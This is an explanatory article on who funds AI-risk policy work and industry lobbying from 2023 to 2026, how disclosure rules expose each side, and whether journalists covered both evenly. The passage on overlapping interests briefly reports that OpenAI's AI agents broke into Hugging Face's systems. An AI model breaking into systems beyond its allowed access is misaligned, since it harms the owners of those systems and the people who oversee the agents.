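# Reporting on the money behind AI risk policy, 2023–2026: did journalists treat both sides alike?

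## Who pays for AI policy work, and how the money can be traced

From 2023, as lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, London and Sacramento took up rules for artificial intelligence, journalists began to investigate who was paying to influence those rules. They traced two flows of money. One came mostly from philanthropists who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. It paid for policy fellows, think tanks and advocacy groups. The other came mostly from technology companies and their investors, and paid for lobbyists, trade associations and campaigns against regulation. People have disagreed ever since about whether the press treated the two groups of funders alike.

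"Money behind concern" is funding for people and groups who want policy to address severe or catastrophic AI risk. "Money behind dismissal" is funding for work that plays down such risk or opposes rules aimed at it. The labels describe what the money funds, which may differ from what the funder believes. For example, a company can warn of catastrophe in public and still pay lobbyists to fight a safety bill.

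### The funders

The largest funder of concern about AI risk is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker known until 18 November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of that movement gives priority to catastrophic AI risk. When it announced its new name, the grantmaker said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, on causes from malaria vaccines to housing, and that it had started funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also said that it had directed over $100 million from other donors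 in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. This makes the funding harder to trace, because a Coefficient grant is no longer necessarily Moskovitz's money.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune with Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Outside evaluators rate the applications, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million for the 2025 round, of which nearly $10 million depended on recipients raising matching money elsewhere. Much of it was for technical research, but the list also includes $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on AI, $1 million for a RAND centre on technology and security, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode. It also includes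 $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns in its own name and also makes grants. Its *Finances* page puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. An earlier version of the page put the 2024 figure at about $17 million, unaudited. The institute's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Tallinn sits on its five-member board.

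The companies on the other side mostly pay for influence as a business expense. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put lobbying on AI at a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet each spending millions. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for many firms at once. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has large AI investments, campaigned against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The political network around the industrialist Charles Koch, which finances free-market think tanks and advocacy groups, differs from these companies in that it came to AI from a long-standing opposition to regulation in general.

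### Where the two sides overlap

OpenAI fits neither camp. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he was to help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, OpenAI might have far more influence than any group that worked on risk alone. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, the company opposed SB 1047.

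Anthropic's ties to safety philanthropy are closer. The same write-up ends by noting that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis went on to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part in it, and Karnofsky joined the staff in 2025. Yet Anthropic also sells AI models and has its own interest in which rules pass. Bloomberg Government reported that the company's lobbying spending, like OpenAI's, reached a new high in the first quarter of 2026. The Future of Life Institute treats Anthropic as part of the industry and refuses its donations.

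By 2026 the philanthropic side had a further stake in the companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that new AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. If the projection is roughly right, much of the money for scrutinising AI companies will come from people who grew rich on those companies' shares. Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reporters who classify all funding as either "safety" or "industry" will therefore misclassify some large sums.

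### What each channel discloses

The basic American document is the lobbying report, a quarterly filing under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers charities, unions and companies on the same terms. The Alliance for Justice's guide *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) lists three tests, and an organisation must register only if it meets all of them: an employee makes more than one lobbying contact, an employee spends more than 20% of their time on lobbying over any three months, and the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A think tank whose staff each spend a tenth of their time lobbying Congress therefore doesn't have to file. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) gives a lower threshold for hired lobbying firms, $3,500 in income from one client.

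Those who do register report a dollar total for the quarter, the bills and issues they worked on, the names of their lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to say which officials they met or what they asked for. They also don't divide the total by issue, so a company that lobbies on tax, privacy and AI reports a single sum. Any figure for "AI lobbying", including the $130 million, therefore depends on how much of each total someone chose to count.

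Lobbying through a coalition can also hide who pays for it. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, a registration must name an affiliated organisation only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying. A member firm that pays its dues but leaves the planning to the coalition's staff can therefore go unnamed.

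Tax filings show some of what lobbying reports leave out. American nonprofits file a public yearly return, Form 990, which gives their income, spending, senior salaries and grants to other organisations. A private foundation must list every grant it makes, with the recipient and the amount. A public charity must list many of its grants but may withhold its donors' names from the public, so reporters usually look for those donors in the givers' own returns. The returns often arrive a year or more after the money moved.

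Tracing money back from a recipient to its donor fails at a donor-advised fund, an account at a large charity from which a donor recommends gifts while the charity appears as the giver. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that the Horizon Institute, which trains and pays policy fellows, received $7.5 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which run such accounts. The compilation lists the purpose of the larger sum as "HEALTH" and does not show who recommended either gift.

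American tax law also sorts nonprofits by how political they may be. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Gifts to it are tax-deductible, but it may lobby only within limits and must stay out of elections. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, may lobby without limit and may spend on elections as long as that is not its main purpose. It does not have to publish its donors' names or, since 2020, give them to the tax authorities. Journalists call election spending through such groups dark money. Both sides of the AI debate use 501(c)(4)s. Donors sometimes disclose gifts that the group could keep private. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $772,000 from Tallinn for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4).

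A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its money is easier to trace than a 501(c)(4)'s because it must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, and anyone can search the filings within weeks. The same rules apply to Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI laws, and to the super PACs of the rival Public First network. But if a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing lists only the 501(c)(4), not its donors.

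In California, organisations that employ lobbyists report their spending to the state each quarter and name the bills they lobbied on. The analyses that legislative committees publish before a vote list each bill's supporters and opponents. A reporter can therefore often learn which side a company took on a state bill and how much it spent on lobbying overall, but not how much it spent on that bill.

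The EU's Transparency Register is the only channel designed with different disclosure rules for companies and nonprofits. A company reports its estimated annual spending on lobbying the EU institutions, as a range. A nonprofit reports its total budget and main sources of funding, and must name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 if the gift exceeded 10% of that budget. The Future of Life Institute refers readers to its entry for information on its European activities and funding. European commissioners and members of the European Parliament also publish their meetings with lobbyists, which members of the US Congress do not have to do.

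Freedom of information requests can produce documents that no register holds, such as emails, briefing notes and a company's suggested amendments. Britain's law covers government departments, and an EU regulation gives access to the EU institutions' documents. The American act covers federal agencies but not Congress or the president's immediate staff, where most of the lobbying on AI bills in Washington takes place. California's legislature has its own, narrower records law.

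### From donor to desk

An outside-funded fellow works in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank while an outside organization pays their salary. The practice is old, and industry uses it too. One cohort of fellows shows how much of the funding a patient reader can trace through public documents.

Tracing the money starts with the donors' records. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records a January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 to train fellows and place them in full-time work on AI or biosecurity policy. Open Philanthropy's page for the grant listed all fifteen fellows with their hosts. Two were in the Senate: Julia Pan at the Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science, and Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. According to a separate Open Philanthropy page of biographies, Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at the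 chipmaker NVIDIA, supported the office's technology and energy portfolio and the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI.

The fellow's salary is harder to find. Dividing the grant by fifteen gives about $191,000 per fellow, but the grant also covered payments to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme. To find the salary, the reporter needs the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). A senator must file this form for anyone on outside pay who works in the office at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks. It records the fellow's hours and pay, and the name and address of whoever provides the pay. The senator files again each quarter and when the fellow leaves, and the Senate Office of Public Records makes the forms public. The reporter can then compare the dates of the fellowship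 with the bills and hearings the office worked on. These records show who paid the fellow and which office he worked in, but not what advice he gave.

The money behind congressional fellowships can be hard to trace. For *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reviewed Senate paperwork, mostly from 2016 to 2018. About 14% of the supervisors' and fellows' disclosure reports left out the source of the money. POGO also compared the files with an alumni directory from the American Association for the Advancement of Science and found both required forms for only 30% of the Senate fellows listed since 2008. Compliance may have improved since then, but the rules themselves also left gaps. The House collected no such forms. Senate fellows had to name their sponsor but not the sponsor's backers, so fellows from an institute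 whose sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute correctly listed only the institute. POGO also described a fellow who took $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society in a year when he worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed.

### What leaves no record, and whom the rules expose

Public filings don't record much of the influence on AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly make a16z their first outside call when they consider moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. A lobbying report can confirm that the firm has lobbyists and contacted the White House, but not that the White House called first or what anyone said. On the philanthropic side, the research papers, private briefings, training courses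 and dinners that shape how a staff member thinks about AI mostly fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, as do friendships and marriages. Open Philanthropy voluntarily disclosed the Karnofsky–Amodei connection, but from August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took down most of the old ones.

Companies also give to think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, but they face weaker disclosure rules than private foundations. A foundation that gives a think tank $500,000 must list the grant on its tax return, while no law requires a company to disclose the same gift if it comes from its operating budget. Some companies list the groups they support, usually without amounts. Large philanthropies disclose much more than the law requires, in searchable databases that give each grant's recipient, purpose and amount. A reporter can therefore use published sources to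 trace in detail, within a few days, who funds the groups concerned about AI risk. To trace corporate gifts, a reporter needs leaked documents or people willing to talk, and the a16z story relied on current and former aides.

Lobbying totals, by contrast, make industry's spending more visible than philanthropy's. Companies disclose a dollar figure every quarter in filings that editors trust, while a philanthropy that pays for fellows and research may show little or no spending in the same data. A story about spending will therefore make industry look overwhelming, while a story about networks will make the philanthropists look unusually well connected, partly because they published their connections. Both stories can be accurate, so a difference in the kind of exposé each side receives is weak evidence of bias until one knows what the reporter could have found.

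The philanthropic records have also become less detailed. The fellows of 2022 were easy to trace because their funder had named each of them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals who receive grants and removed names from some older pages, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*. It left some grants out altogether, partly because publicity could help the opponents of grantees who work on contentious political issues. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the "radical transparency" of the early years "didn't scale well" and that separate lists for each fund have replaced the central database. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* still promises to publish the "vast majority" of grants, but the explanatory pages that used to accompany most of them ended in mid-2025.

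## Three answers to whether the press was even-handed

Critics have made three different complaints about the coverage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, argues that reporters went easy on the funders of groups concerned about AI risk. Effective altruists and writers who sympathise with AI safety say that reporters treated philanthropy as a plot and corporate lobbying as normal business. Some academics and advocates who work on bias, labour and privacy think that the philanthropic and corporate networks both serve the same AI companies, and that the fight between them has squeezed out people worried about AI's present harms. Many of these critics have allies or backers of their own, which affects how far their choice of examples can be trusted.

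### "Who underwrites their work?"

Before she turned to AI, Weiss-Blatt wrote *The Techlash*, a book about the public argument over social media and Big Tech. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she says that outlets flooded readers with talk of extinction in 2023, the year *Time* printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. A *Guardian* writer said that his article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. In an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

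She objects most to what these stories left out. Two overlapping movements had spent years developing the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. They were effective altruism and the rationalist community, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. She writes that journalists "rarely mentioned" the movements' biggest funders, whom she names as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud.

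She thinks the omission matters because nobody can check a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so readers have to judge the forecaster instead. To do that, they need to know who is speaking, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays. She asks reporters to raise those questions whenever a story invokes the fear of out-of-control AI. She wants them to "situate their warnings within the networks that produce them", not to denounce the warnings.

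Her best example is the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars, so a reporter who covers its lobbying in Washington shouldn't leave readers thinking it is a small nonprofit. She also wants interviewers to use the lobbying record. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that only the next generation of models worries him. She suggests a reporter could point out to him that his group had lobbied for restrictions that would have covered models already out of date.

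Weiss-Blatt also believes that the money changed the debate. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's coverage, she used effective-altruist organisations' published grant data to estimate that they had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. She also traced how the warnings moved from newspapers into politics. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, who had said that he did not expect humanity to survive the century, later proposed a global AI "kill switch" in the House of Lords. By November 2025 her estimate of the money had passed $1 billion, according to Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

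The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar complaint about coverage of a September 2026 story. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic with a public post about the danger of superintelligence, which more than a hundred million people read within a day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" as the public discovered that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) says most outlets described a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became frightened. According to Goertzel, Coxon had belonged to the safety movement before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and he timed his exit with help from the movement's practised media operation.

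If Goertzel is right about the history, readers should have heard it, because a long-held belief is different evidence from a sudden change of mind. But a shared belief and some friendly publicity don't show that anyone directed Coxon. He left two months before his shares vested, which makes money an unlikely motive. Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". Goertzel also has a position in this debate, as the founder of SingularityNET, a project to build advanced AI.

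The obvious reply to Weiss-Blatt is that reporters did name the donors. Politico's October 2023 report on outside-funded fellows, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, named Moskovitz and Cari Tuna in its second paragraph and Bankman-Fried soon after. Coverage has since grown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) told general readers in April that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. In August, Pirate Wires (2026) warned that the share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could bring well over $100 billion in charitable money. Josh Marshall, founder of the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, took up the question there in October in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* Some reporters have also investigated the donors' support for journalism, as in the Washington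 Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, about the Tarbell fellowship.

Weiss-Blatt concedes that some leading AI journalists write about the funders. Her claim is stronger if it concerns routine news, meaning short items that just quote a warning, and she may well be right about those. However, she gives figures for the tone of headlines but not for how often stories named a donor, so "rarely" remains her impression.

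Weiss-Blatt also applies her test to only one side. Her rule is that whenever people make sweeping predictions under uncertainty, reporters should ask what motivates the forecast. That rule also covers a venture capitalist who predicts that AI will bring abundance. She says that utopian forecasts have flaws, but gives a reason for not pursuing them: "While the AI optimists build, the AI doomsayers seek to pause/stop their work". She doesn't say in the article who funds her own work. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technologies, cites her in its paper on the AI "technopanic".

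Disclosure alone would probably not satisfy Weiss-Blatt. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she accused a documentary of false balance because it put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as a Harry Potter fan fiction writer. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and has warned about AI for most of the years since. Anyone who thinks the warnings are baseless will see a respectful quotation as soft treatment, even with full disclosure. An editor who thinks they are plausible can accept her advice about funding and still reject her complaint about balance.

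### Philanthropy as a plot, lobbying as business

Some effective altruists read the same Politico reporting and drew the opposite conclusion. In their online discussions, one complained that the reporter, Brendan Bordelon, made industry lobbying look like business as usual and philanthropy look weird and possibly nefarious. Such complaints are weak evidence by themselves, because they come from members of the movement he was scrutinizing. But another effective altruist thought it perfectly reasonable to report the investments, board seats and marriage that tied Open Philanthropy to AI companies. A third, who had read Bordelon's work on other technology lobbies, found him no harsher on effective altruists than on anyone else.

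The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* supports the complaint with spending figures. It criticizes a Politico article that called AI safety groups "doomsayers" in reporting on their lobbying. Two of the groups had each spent $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, and the Future of Life Institute had spent $500,000 since 2020. The magazine assumed that the two groups would spend at that rate for a full year and added about $150,000 for the institute, for a total of $950,000. It compared this with $957 million, CNBC's tally of all 2023 federal lobbying spending by companies that lobbied on AI, a ratio of about a thousand to one. The magazine acknowledged that most of the corporate money had gone to other issues, but when it assumed that a fifth concerned AI, the ratio was still 200 to one.

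*The Technoskeptic* claims that Politico's editors could have found the larger figure in "literally 30 seconds" but left it out, either from laziness or because it would have ruined the story. The magazine blames "access journalism", the dependence of technology reporters on the companies they cover, but offers no evidence about how the editors decided. Its founder, Mo Lotman, wrote that the magazine was "not trying to be balanced" because opinion already favoured technology by a thousand to one.

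A sentence comparing the two sides' spending would have helped Politico's readers, but the ratio is weak. The one-fifth share is a guess. The corporate list includes Spotify, Dropbox and Anthropic, which hardly form a single camp against regulation. And the philanthropists spend most of their money on things other than lobbying. Weiss-Blatt puts their spending at half a billion dollars over the ten years to 2023, an average of $50 million a year. The corporate total is about 19 times that, or about four times if only a fifth of it concerned AI. These ratios err in the other direction, understating industry's lead in policy spending, because much of the philanthropic money paid for technical research. Industry spent more by each of these measures, but the size of the gap varies enormously.

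The philanthropists may be ahead of industry in one kind of influence, the funding of AI policy fellows and staff. An interviewee in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called that money "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the philanthropists' favour. A reporter who writes about fellows is therefore covering the part of the contest where industry's lobbying advantage is least relevant.

The complaint about wording is easier to check. Politico's October 2023 headline said that a billionaire-backed network "took over Washington". Within days, Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". That month, the Naked Capitalism post *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) said that grant money was being "laundered" through the Horizon Institute. All three relied on the same facts. But Open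 Philanthropy had itself publicly named the first fellows, which is evidence against the claim that it acted covertly.

Politico's earlier reporting had made the stronger words easier to use. It quoted David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, who thought that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to its funder. People can reasonably disagree about whether a separate nonprofit hides a donor or just administers a programme, but the word "laundered" assumes that it hides one.

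By 2026 some writers had gone further. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article ran in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper that the technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded. Such examples are good evidence of how activists and opinion writers talk about the philanthropists, but much weaker evidence of how newsrooms do. A fair test would compare what one newsroom wrote about each side.

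People with no link to AI safety support the other half of the complaint, that reporters treat corporate influence as normal. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023), a piece of press criticism on a reader-supported progressive site, examined coverage of Congress's meetings with technology executives. *The New York Times* had written that lawmakers "leaned on" industry leaders for "guidance on regulation", which the piece called a euphemism for lobbying. A Texas broadcaster had described the executives as "industry experts". Several outlets praised Representative Don Beyer, vice chair of the House AI Caucus, as a model legislator, and the *Times* admired his evening classes in AI. In praising him, none of them mentioned that he had traded shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company while he sat on a House subcommittee on science and technology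 oversight.

The information about Beyer's trades came from the *Times* itself, which had reported in 2022 that 97 members of Congress held stock in companies their committees could affect. So the paper investigated the conflict in one story and left it out of others. Weiss-Blatt makes the same complaint about coverage of Moskovitz and Tallinn. Both sides may therefore have noticed the same pattern at newspapers, in which investigative reporters look into financial interests but reporters on daily deadlines quote the senator or the scientist without mentioning those interests.

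Robert Wright, in his newsletter NonZero, added a case from the spring of 2026. The *New York Post* columnist Lydia Moynihan had written that socialists, Hollywood unions, January 6 organisers and Chinese officials were now "aligned in trying to slow down American AI development". She supported this with a quote from Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI. Wright pointed out that the group is backed by a super PAC, Leading the Future, whose donors include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. Leamer had spent the same week attacking Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese experts to an online discussion of AI risk. Wright argued that technology investors pay for such messaging because casting critics as unpatriotic discourages both national regulation and international agreements.

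Wright called the tactic McCarthyism but conceded that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired and that he expected nothing like the Hollywood blacklists. Wright has his own connections to the story, since both Americans on Sanders's panel had appeared on his podcast, including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. His example is still a good one, because the column was an exposé of who funds concern about AI risk, yet it relied on a spokesman for those funding the dismissal of that concern.

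People who make the "plot" complaint have to account for novelty. Readers already expect technology companies to lobby, but they didn't expect a Facebook co-founder's foundation to be paying for staff in Senate offices, so a reporter had good reason to write that story even if industry spent more. Novelty can explain why the arrangement got attention, but not why writers called it infiltration.

### Two networks, the same companies

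Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made much of the criticism in Politico's October 2023 report. Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress gives technology "one shot" and then loses interest. He and Raji argued that if lawmakers use that chance on machines that might one day take over, they won't write rules for systems that already spread bias and misinformation, threaten copyright and weaken privacy.

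They also thought the proposed remedy would help the wrong people. Some senators wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Raji expected that only a few firms could afford to comply, so licensing would protect incumbents such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Moskovitz. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. On this account, nobody needs to be lying about extinction, because sincere donors can pay for sincere experts whose favourite policy happens to suit the companies.

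Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the proposed rules would put costs "specifically" on the richest companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. He called the idea that the group or its funders acted for financial gain "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. The companies' positions don't fully match Raji's account either. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

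Levine's argument depends on which models a law covers. A rule that covers only the most expensive models may well leave small firms alone, while a broad licensing requirement would burden them. So whether the funders' agenda served the incumbents depends on the particular bills, not on the funders' friendships and investments.

The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) extends the argument from licensing to the whole idea of superhuman AI. The institute, a New York research group that studies AI's social consequences, claims that warnings of extinction help industry in four ways. They advertise the product by implying that a machine powerful enough to end the world must be worth investing in. They feed the belief that America has to beat China. They reduce the policy debate to going faster or slower. And they make engineers the experts on everything, at the expense of people such as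 nurses who know how AI works on a ward or parents fighting facial recognition in schools. The institute concludes that those most vocal about existential risk have sped the industry along "as much" as anyone.

The institute also relied heavily on doubts that AI would get much better, and those doubts now look wrong. That weakens the charge of distraction, because the closer very powerful AI is, the less of a distraction its dangers are. The claim about advertising holds up better, but it needs evidence that the warnings attracted investment that would not have come otherwise. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for the think tank RAND, gave a simpler answer in 2023, saying that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

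Foundations also fund work on present harms. The AI Now Institute has refused corporate donations since mid-2022 and relies on foundation grants. It says that these grants mostly support its general goals and that funders don't dictate its findings. RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico much the same about Open Philanthropy's grants. A reporter who doubts such assurances from one side should also doubt them from the other.

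Natasha Lennard applied the argument to a newer case in September 2026, after Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), an opinion column for *The Intercept*, she found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, but wrote that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms either way, and that the same people are likely to profit from both AI and investment in AI safety. *The Intercept* itself began with money from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The timing is suggestive, but telling the public that their product might kill everyone is a risky way for executives to protect their companies from regulation.

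Amba Kak, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, has a less suspicious explanation. She says public fear of AI has made it impossible for the companies to oppose every rule, so each is trying to put itself "in the driver's seat". This would explain why a company can support regulation in public and fight particular bills, whether or not its executives' fear is real.

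Nick Heer, a Canadian who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, applied this scepticism to the press. His post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the same *New York Post* column that annoyed Wright. Moynihan had relied on Leamer and on a report in which the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a "tight network of donors" around Moskovitz had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. She did not tell readers who funds Build American AI. Heer, like Wright, identified the funder as Leading the Future, and added that the same operation was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread its message about the Chinese threat.

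Heer also found that the Bull Moose Project, the source of the report, shares an address and has financial links with the Conservative Partnership Institute. President Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. Heer compared the report to a conspiracy theorist's board of red string, ominous and hard to follow.

The Bull Moose Project's own summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, gives enough figures to show what its totals contain. The $5.9 billion already spent includes all $3.9 billion in grants that Coefficient Giving has distributed, some of it for malaria vaccines and housing. The $37.8 billion is promised future giving, much of which depends on Anthropic's founders selling their shares. The $611 million in political donations includes $135 million from Moskovitz. The summary also counts Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, among the funders, though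 he is a prominent AI optimist. The *Post* misreported the $611 million, saying that part of it had gone to safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, while the summary describes all of it as political giving. Aiden Buzzetti, the project's president, found real donors and grants, but the headline number measures the wealth and general giving of people who fund AI safety and of some people who do not fund it.

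Heer was critical of both sides. He noted that Anthropic had given $20 million to the rival Public First. In his view, rich and unlikeable people were arguing over whether OpenAI or Anthropic should write the rules, and "neither" was apparently not an option. He added that both camps treat Chinese AI as a threat, while people outside the United States and China have reason to worry about both countries. In June 2026 Molly White, an independent critic of the technology industry, similarly said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the election fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

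Heer and White describe a different conflict from the one Raji saw in 2023. She feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from rules that the philanthropists wanted. By 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposing campaigns, which makes a single industry agenda seem unlikely. Describing the conflict as a duel is also incomplete, because Michigan Public reported that Meta was funding its own super PACs in Texas and California. The narrower claim that money from AI companies now funds both sides of the election fight is well supported.

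Politico's October 2023 report offers mixed evidence on how the press treated the people this contest pushed aside. It gives Raji and Venkatasubramanian more space than most of the people they criticise, but much less space to their own programme. A September 2023 Capitol briefing on AI and civil rights, held by Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives, gets a short passage near the end. Reporters did call critics concerned with AI's present harms, but mainly to ask what they thought of effective altruists.

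### What the three disagree about

Much of the quarrel comes down to four questions, and only some of them are about journalism.

- Is a cause an interest in the way that profit is? Weiss-Blatt thinks a reporter should disclose a movement's beliefs and donors just as she would disclose a shareholding. Open Philanthropy's defenders see a moral difference between paying to prevent a disaster and paying to protect revenue. Lennard thinks the money has merged anyway, and there is something in this, since the next large wave of safety philanthropy depends, as Stan reported, on the AI companies' share listings.

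- Should scrutiny follow the amount of money? *The Technoskeptic* says yes, and on that rule industry deserves most of the stories. Weiss-Blatt cares more about concentration, since she believes that a handful of donors created a field with hundreds of organisations. For Raji the relevant gap is the one between effective altruists and civil rights groups. She described the effective altruists as "so organized", and ideology and coordination worried her as well as money.

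- Did reporters use different words for the same conduct? "Covertly", "infiltrates" and "doomsayers" are on the record, and so is "guidance" for what executives tell senators. These come from different publications writing about different kinds of influence, so they can't establish a double standard at any one of them. Weiss-Blatt would object even to identical wording, because she thinks that one side's claims are baseless and that equal treatment flatters them.

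- Did anyone show influence, or only imply it? David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed "propaganda money" for American distrust of AI and cited Weiss-Blatt's research. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires paid to spread. Better evidence of influence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He wrote in 2024 that the site's ideas had clearly influenced leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI companies. But he was describing people who had read essays and attended workshops, and a list of grants would have missed most of that. *The Technoskeptic* applies the same standard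 in the other direction and says that Politico offered no evidence of regulatory capture, only a theory about who might gain.

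## What equal scrutiny means, and whether a cause is a conflict of interest

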